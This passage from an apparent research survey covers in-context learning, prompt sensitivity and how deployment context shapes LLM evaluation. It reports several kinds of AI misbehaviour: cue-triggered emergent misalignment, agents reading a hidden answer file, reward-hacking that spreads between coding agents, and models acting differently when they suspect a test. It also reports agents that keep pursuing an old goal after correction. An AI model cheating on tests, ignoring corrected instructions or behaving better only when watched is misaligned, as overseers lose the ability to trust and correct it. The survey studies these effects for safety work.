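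Newer tests also show that DeepSeek's warning doesn't hold as a general rule. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions. R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, improved steadily on mathematics as the number grew, while models without reasoning training were unstable and sometimes got worse. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens. These results don't rule out a loss between 0 and 16 solutions. The team also found that using the most similar problems as demonstrations gave worse results than using dissimilar ones, which may partly explain why the closely matched solutions in *From Harm to Help* did so much harm.

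Results from 2026 are mixed on whether demonstrations help. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character-level tasks, Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched on scored 0.819 with one demonstration and 0.886 with four. It did better still with reasoning switched off. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports substantial gains for GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on a task that involves tracking positions in a graph. That experiment suppressed the models' reasoning, so it doesn't show how demonstrations affect them in normal use. In *Absurd World* (2026), adding demonstrations to the puzzles lowered the accuracy of R1's May 2025 version from 100% to between 88% and 98%.

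*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that as context grew longer, even high-quality context eventually lowered performance below the baselines. Long context may do this by shortening the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a long input to mathematics problems reduced Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. The effect also appeared in every reasoning checkpoint of another model, Olmo 3.

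DeepSeek's advice therefore still makes sense for hard, self-contained problems, but demonstrations can help a reasoning model when they supply information that the question lacks. Reasoning can also help models learn from long documents. In *CL-bench*, more reasoning effort improved learning from the context in most of nine leading models, by up to 5.7 percentage points. The equation with a prior and a rate is too simple for reasoning models, because a demonstration changes how long they reason as well as which answer they favour.

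### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three ways to prevent it: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. All three greatly reduced misbehaviour in ordinary tests, often to zero, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training data or the added instruction.

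In one experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip. When the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, including some unrelated to recipes.

The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary prompts. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, a harmless instruction to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%, an increase of at least 4.3 in log odds. Eight or nine demonstrations would add that much for the base model in the table above.

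Training on harmless examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, only 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers to prompts with the coding cue were misaligned, but that was still about ten times the rate without the cue. An evaluator who sampled 100 answers to prompts with the cue would have a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

The cues can be hard to guess. Models trained with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing could also show the unwanted persona when told never to adopt such a character. However, models trained on their own outputs, or on data that included reasoning, generally had lower rates of conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised training and did not test full reinforcement learning. They cite a more realistic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat removed misalignment from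 chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of models acting as agents.

Someone with access to the training data is more likely to find the risky prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a group of prompts was, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Evaluators could use this distance to choose test prompts, but outsiders usually don't have the data to calculate it.

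### Why a verified result may not hold for the next version

Evidence about one set of weights doesn't automatically apply to another. A bound on the failure rate estimated from random prompts applies only to the model that answered them. An update may change behaviour on other prompts but not on those. If the two post-trained models in the table were successive versions of one product, a test with five demonstrations would not reveal the difference between them.

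New training data can also introduce new cues. A test suite written for the previous version would include the formatting request that caused trouble in that version, but not a cue that affects behaviour only because of data added since.

Testing an earlier and a later version of a model isn't enough to predict how a version between them will behave. Dubiński and colleagues found that, for some questions, misalignment under the coding cue was highest in models trained on an intermediate share of insecure code. Repeating the same training also may not reproduce a verified result. Among models that differed only in their random seed, the same role-playing prompt brought out the unwanted persona in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others.

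## How the choice, order and format of examples change the result

Even with fixed weights, a model's score on a test can depend on how the prompt presents the demonstrations. Adding "pebble → dax" to the dax and wug prompt should matter, because it gives the model new evidence for the doubled-letter rule. But swapping two lines or replacing the arrows with colons adds no evidence, so the answer for "coffee" should stay the same.

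It is harder to say whether other changes should affect the result. Swapping one pair of invented labels for another should make no difference, but swapping "foo" and "bar" for "positive" and "negative" gives more information about the task. Two randomly drawn sets of four labelled film reviews are equally good as demonstrations, but they contain slightly different evidence, so even an ideal learner would score slightly differently with each.

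### How many equivalent prompts there are

Ten demonstrations have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If an evaluator also picks the ten from a pool of 100, the number of ordered choices is

100 × 99 × … × 91 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹

A computer running a million prompts a second would need about two million years to try them all on a single query. Each alternative format adds as many prompts again, so evaluators can test only a sample of them.

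### The early measurements

The best-known measurements used models that are now several generations old. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights classify film reviews by sentiment, with four labelled reviews in the prompt as examples. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

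"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) traced GPT-3's sensitivity to the choice, order and format of examples to three biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt (majority bias), labels near the end of it (recency bias), and labels that were common words in its training data. Recency could outweigh frequency: when a prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The bias towards common words appeared in a topic test where the classes were equally common, but the model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

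These biases mostly shift the probabilities in the same direction for every input, so they can be partly corrected. Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with "N/A", which should favour neither label, and in one prompt the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review that the model rates 60% positive then scores 0.600/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.400/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer changes to negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

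In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that accuracy still varied considerably with the order of examples after this correction. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on 11 classification datasets, mostly with four demonstrations in up to 24 orders. On some tasks, accuracy varied less with larger models. On film reviews, its standard deviation across prompts was 10.7 points for the GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and 0.6 for the largest. But the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points when it classified sentences as subjective or objective. Good orders also didn't transfer between models. One that gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down.

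In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the format: separators, spacing, capitalisation and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Format could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time.

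The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of formats tried, so we can't compare it directly with a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap among ten randomly chosen formats averages about 3.1 standard deviations. A gap of 7.5 points then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4, much smaller than the headline figure of 76.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring

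A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program fails to recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that such scoring errors account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, wording each prompt in 12 ways. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, such as searching for a fixed pattern or comparing the probabilities of the options, and then with another language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

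On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across wordings was 28 points when scoring compared option probabilities and 0.5 points when it used the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between different wordings' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little across wordings with either method.

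Scoring alone can greatly change measured accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports results from three programs that extracted final answers from the same saved Qwen3-8B outputs on 1,319 mathematics word problems. The resulting accuracies ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

The objection is strong for studies of format. Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of answer options, so some of the largest gaps they found may be artefacts. The objection is weaker for order, which Hua and colleagues did not vary. When a negative final example makes a model label most reviews negative, the model's most probable answer has changed, and a more lenient judge would still mark the incorrect labels as errors.

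The paper's check with human annotators also found some real sensitivity to wording. The annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 wordings. Every wording led to the same verdict for 73% of questions, and for the other 27% at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. On a benchmark of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Average accuracy can stay steady because these changes can cancel out.

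### How far the effects have shrunk

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. It tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano, on classification and reasoning tasks. For each task, it drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten orders. Reordering a set produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples produced 2.3. For GPT-5 nano, the figures were 2.3 for order and 2.0 for choice.

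A standard deviation of two points is far below the 10.7 that Lu and colleagues found for a small GPT-3 model on film reviews, but close to the 2.4 implied by the median gap in the format study. The typical effect may therefore have shrunk less than the extreme ones. Li and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models.

Current models' scores often change very little when only the instructions change. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), eight reasoning models answered 1,037 law-school admission questions with three styles of prompt and no demonstrations. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%. Scores this high leave little room for variation, but two small models that scored around 60% also varied by no more than 1.5 points. A short test can make a model look much more sensitive to instructions than it is. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of those small models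 had ranged from 53.2% to 70.1%.

The remaining sensitivity depends on the kind of change. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the premises of a logic problem changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises, which also left the correct answer unchanged, lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) found that shuffling the letters of answer options changed the overall accuracy of three models that take both images and text by at most 1.4 points, but changed their accuracy on single tasks by up to 6.9 points.

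Order still matters a lot when a model has to combine evidence from across a long input. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 recent models 2,000 short items, 55% of which belonged to one category, and asked which category was more common. Two models had correctly classified each item when shown it individually. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of seven arrangements was at least 40 points for every model, and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

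The models usually did best when the majority came first, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias. Among 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, 72% mainly mentioned items from the beginning, and they typically stopped within the first 200 items. The items had no labels, so this tested aggregation rather than learning from demonstrations. Most of the arrangements also grouped the items by category, which a random shuffle would almost never do, so the result is better evidence of the risk from unusual orders in long prompts than of how much results ordinarily vary.

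### Hundreds or thousands of demonstrations

Newer models' longer context windows can hold far more demonstrations than GPT-3's could. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) were among the first to use hundreds or thousands of them. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that such studies found substantial gains over few-shot prompting on various tasks.

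*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured the gains from adding examples to the prompt on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B by 36.8 points on average. The choice of examples also mattered less as their number grew. On banking queries, examples similar to the query beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt had one example, but by only 4.9 points when it had 1,500. Two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, stopped improving fairly early on the one dataset they were tested on.

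Randomly reordering 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as randomly reordering 10. But when Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. Copying examples from a spreadsheet sorted by category could easily cause this failure, and someone who tested only random orders would almost certainly miss it.

Order may affect worked solutions to reasoning problems differently. Chung and colleagues report that accuracy varied more between orders as they added solutions, but their figures don't consistently show this increase. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, the standard deviation in accuracy over five orders was 0.9 points with 16 solutions and 0.8 with 128.

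They also compared an order in which the solutions progressed smoothly from one to the next with an order that changed direction abruptly. With 16 geometry solutions, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%. A badly chosen order can thus lower even a fairly recent reasoning model's score by nearly eight points, although here the difference almost disappeared with more demonstrations.

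### Interference from earlier examples

Earlier examples can also make predictions worse when they come from a different task. *When Context Sticks* describes small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs. The researchers then gave the models prompts with up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, and had them predict another value of the quadratic function.

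Without linear examples, the error was almost always zero once the prompt contained more than two quadratic examples. Linear examples at the start of the prompt raised the error, and more of them raised it further. Additional quadratic examples helped, but each one helped less than the last. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest from the linear examples, though they had become worse at linear functions. Networks that saw both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least.

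No training prompt switched tasks partway through, so training did not teach the networks to discard earlier examples. Language models are trained on plenty of text that changes subject, and the study makes no quantitative claim about them. But it cites an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered every question about short stories correctly when each story had its own context, but only about 75% when eight stories shared one. Material that builds up in a context during ordinary use could interfere in the same way.

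### What a single score means

A benchmark score from one prompt is one draw from the distribution of scores over all equivalent prompts. Suppose an evaluator makes five prompts with random example order and format, and runs two models on each.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 76% | 2 |
| 2 | 84% | 78% | 6 |
| 3 | 71% | 77% | −6 |
| 4 | 82% | 76% | 6 |
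| 5 | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Mean | 79% | 77% | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 points | 1.0 point | 4.9 |

With prompt 2 alone, the evaluator would report that A is six points better, and with prompt 3 alone, that B is. Over all five prompts, A leads by two points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of

2 ± 2.78 × 4.9/√5 ≈ −4 to 8

(The factor 2.78 is standard for five measurements.) The data therefore don't show which model is better on average. A useful report would give A's result as a mean of 79%, with a standard deviation of 5 points and a range of 71–84%, over five prompts with random order and format. It would also state how the evaluator drew the prompts and scored the answers.

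Testing more prompts would narrow the interval around the mean but wouldn't make A's accuracy vary less between prompts. A developer who always uses the same prompt mainly needs the score for that prompt. If users write their own prompts, B may be the better choice despite its lower mean, because its results are more predictable.

Individual answers can change even when the overall score barely does. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* added irrelevant premises to its problems, 14.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A report should therefore also give the share of questions that the model gets right with some prompts and wrong with others.

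The lowest score in a sample is also weak evidence of how badly the worst possible prompt would score. If the five prompts are independent draws, a sixth has a one-in-six chance of scoring below all of them. With 1,000 prompts the chance falls to about one in 1,000, but a new lowest score could still be far below the rest, as it was when the demonstrations were sorted by label.

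## How deployment changes the context

Researchers wrote or selected most of the prompts in the experiments so far. A deployed *agent* builds much of its context while it works. *Slipstream* (2026) describes how the model reasons over its existing context and calls a tool, such as a web search, and how the result enters the context before the next step.

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to rebuild the shop's invoicing program and tells it not to edit the tests. Over several hours, the agent's context might come to include the following.

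| Content | Who chooses it | Could a pre-release test have contained it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The company that runs the agent | Yes, if testers had a copy |
| The engineer's request and corrections | The engineer | Similar ones |
| Retrieved documents, such as tax rules | A search program, from text by outsiders | Only documents that already existed |
| Tool results, such as error messages | Nobody; they depend on the shop's files and servers | Only with a copy of those systems |
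| The agent's own earlier actions | The model | Only from a similar run of the same model |
| Summaries of older material | The model, or a second model | Only from a similar long run |
| Memories from earlier sessions | The model or the memory software | No, if the sessions took place after release |
| Messages from other agents | Other models, perhaps from other companies | Only if testers ran the same models together |

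The engineer controls only one of these eight sources.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a model on realistic contexts by reusing past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often several kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and compared these rates with those in the newer model's real conversations after release.

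Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, where the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including how tools behaved. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose contexts consist largely of tool results. The main study also replayed only one reply per conversation and left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

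### Tasks that arrive over several turns

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this hurts language models' performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts, at most one per turn.

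All 15 models did worse on all six types of task when the instructions came in pieces over several messages, with an average drop of 39%. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, scores stayed at 95% of the original, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. The 90th-percentile score, which shows what a model can do in a good run, fell by 16% on average. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the tasks, but much less consistently. They tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on it. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions.

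The loss is smaller in newer models but hasn't disappeared. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so single-message tests don't reliably show which model will lose least in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that retrieve documents and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the loss isn't inevitable.

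### The agent's own history

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the problem comes from a model's own words. They replaced all its earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 13.3 on programming, where earlier code is often useful. Deleting an agent's history is therefore not a general remedy.

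An agent may also take over work that another model began. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents traded shares with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour low emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the newer models kept to it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. All the models inherited the same 30-step history, so the result shows that drift can pass between models but not how often it would.

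In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, which their earlier actions in the context still reflected. Sonnet's reasoning version usually switched to the new goal. A company that corrects an agent's instructions partway through a task can't assume that the agent will follow the correction.

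### What summaries leave out

When a context nears its limit, most agent software uses *compaction*, in which a model summarises the earlier material and the agent continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model writes the summary before it is clear what information will be needed next, and that each new summary builds on the last, so information dropped from one is missing from later ones. A summary also restates the agent's situation in new words. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), this can change what seems settled and how much caution seems appropriate.

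Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked whether summaries kept three rules against cheating during long programming tasks. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted an average of 1.93, despite the software's instruction to keep constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

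They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The engineer's rule against editing the tests belongs to the last group. An agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but a rule given in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. In this software, compaction kept the system prompt but not the user's first message, so the system prompt is a safer place for such rules.

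The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so it did not start because compaction dropped the rules. An agent that was already cheating may have been less likely to repeat the rule in its summary.

### Feedback loops

An agent's outputs can also change the world that its later inputs describe. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues showed that this feedback can make a model over-optimise a stated goal even though its weights are fixed, an effect they called *in-context reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts an example in which an agent trying to maximise engagement on social media becomes more toxic as it processes its own previous outputs.

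Small increases can compound. Suppose each new post is 10% more toxic than the last. A test of one step would show a 10% increase, but after ten steps the newest post would be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as toxic as the first.

Later studies have tested related loops instead of repeating that experiment. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent models often change their code to fit incorrect test results. In *SpecBench* (2026), models used a public score to improve a program repeatedly, and the gap between that score and a hidden one widened with each step.

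Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a file containing the answer hidden on the computer. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had read it once almost always read it again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive. A simpler explanation is that the model now knew where the answer was. Researchers have to control what each model sees to tell whether past cheating itself encourages more.

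### How cheating spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing special code for test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

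When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

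Of the agents who saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and compared records with no cheats to records with one. The share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

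Vaid then tried to stop the spread. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Change to the context | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| A note that the test was known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent's note in the record that it had stopped | 96% | 93% |
| A warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
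| Two warnings in the chat, with one unlabelled cheater among six teammates | 76% | 3% |

Warnings worked much less well after the software had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats cheated too.

Vaid tested whether the behaviour carries over by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on the earlier conversation remaining in context.

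The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating does not always spread.

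The main limits are that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, that Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and that 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model.

### Learning, imitation or permission

No weights changed in these experiments, so the effect is in-context learning in the broad sense. It is less clear what the agents took from the record.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents were not simply copying text. They could have learned a method from the record, and showing single agents a working cheat with no source raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. But many agents cheated without any example once they knew how acceptance worked, so they already had the method from training.

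Vaid favours the explanation that the "accepted" label works as permission. The same cheat spread far more when it was labelled accepted in the record than when it was labelled rejected or left unlabelled, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The effect of repetition also fits, because the first accepted cheat would provide most of the evidence about what the software accepts. For GPT-4.1, the first one added about 4.1 to the log odds of cheating, and the next two together added only 0.9. We would expect the later cheats to add more if each were a separate demonstration of a method.

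However, permission doesn't fully explain the cheating, because 68% of agents still cheated after the line about the audit and the penalty. "Accepted" can also mean that a solution earns credit, whether or not the rules allow it. An experiment could separate these meanings by using a record in which a cheat is marked as having earned full credit and broken the rules.

### Contexts that look like tests

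If agents infer what is acceptable from their context, they may also infer whether anyone is testing them. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters for safety if a model behaves differently in the two cases. Suppose a model recognises a share s of tests, and acts unsafely at rate u₁ when it recognises a test and u₀ when it does not. The test then measures

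s·u₁ + (1 − s)·u₀

while the rate in real use, if the model never mistakes it for a test, is u₀.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation and 39% of those where it did not. If these were its rates when it did and did not recognise a test, its measured rate would be 36% if it recognised a fifth of the tests and 24% if it recognised all of them. The figures don't prove that the suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because some scenarios may have been both more obviously artificial and more obviously dangerous. In one episode, the model concluded that it was probably meant to carry out an unsafe pour as part of the evaluation, and did so.

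Models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use. The chance that a model ranked a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation ranged from 76% to 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. The models were prompted to look for tests, and they may recognise them less often when unprompted.

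A developer can also count how often a model mentions being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than earlier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests with the rate on real prompts and finds them similar, except in tests of attempts to bypass safeguards. These counts can miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently in evaluations without mentioning the evaluations in its reasoning.

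Looking inside the model avoids this problem but raises others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's activations. This doesn't show that the models use the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, provides causal evidence by changing the relevant activations, and argues that benchmarks measure different, only partly related aspects of evaluation awareness. Replaying real conversations removes many of the cues, and Williams and colleagues found that it brought signs of evaluation awareness much closer to the level in real use.

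### Compression in deployed models

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so the version users get may differ from the one testers examined. One compression method, *quantisation*, stores the weights with less precision. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports that quantised models did slightly worse than the originals on many-shot tasks, but showed the same trend as more demonstrations were added.

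*Cache compression* shrinks or discards the stored keys and values that attention uses to read earlier tokens, which amounts to removing part of the context. In *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026), few-shot tasks were fairly robust to compression, while summarisation was highly sensitive. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) found that prompts with fewer demonstrations suffered more. When a prompt contains several instructions, some degrade faster than others, and *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that the damage depends on both the compression method and the model. The 2026 comparison used only two models, of 7 and 8 billion weights, so it is weak evidence of how compression affects frontier models.

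## What a prompt can in principle make a model do

Experiments with replayed conversations and planted cheats show how a model behaves in some contexts. Theorists have asked which functions a model with fixed weights can compute when someone chooses only the prompt.

### Choosing weights and choosing prompts

Neural networks, including transformers, can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, but the familiar proofs of this let the weights depend on the function. If M_θ(x) is the output of a model with weights θ on an input x, they have the form

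for every function f and error ε, there are weights θ such that |M_θ(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x

The question about prompts changes the order:

there are weights θ such that, for every f and ε, there is a prompt p with |M_θ(p, x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x

Petrov (2025) calls this second property universal in-context approximation. One set of weights has to work for every function, so greater accuracy must come from a longer prompt instead of a larger model.

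Much of this research concerns *soft prompts*, which are lists of vectors that are fed into the first layer and need not correspond to any tokens. *Prefix-tuning* inserts chosen vectors at every layer. Someone typing text can do neither. Soft prompts can do everything that text can, so a proof that soft prompts cannot do something also applies to text, but a proof that soft prompts can do something may not.

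Most functions from inputs to answers would take a long text prompt to specify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^50,000 ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token input, but only 50,000^L prompts of L tokens. Nearly all of these assignments therefore need a prompt of at least 50,000 tokens, about as long as a list of the answers. A short prompt can only select one of the relatively few functions that the weights make easy to reach.

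### Looking up a function and interpolating one

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved the first result of this kind, for functions whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. They rounded inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. For example, if the input and the output are each a number between 0 and 1, rounded to one of ten values, there are 10¹⁰ functions. They used the prompt to select one of these functions, and constructed a transformer that gives the right output for every combination of prompt and input.

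Using a hundred values instead of ten gives 10²⁰⁰ functions and requires a different, deeper transformer. Petrov objects that the weights aren't really fixed, since they depend on the accuracy required, and that the network has memorised every possible function.

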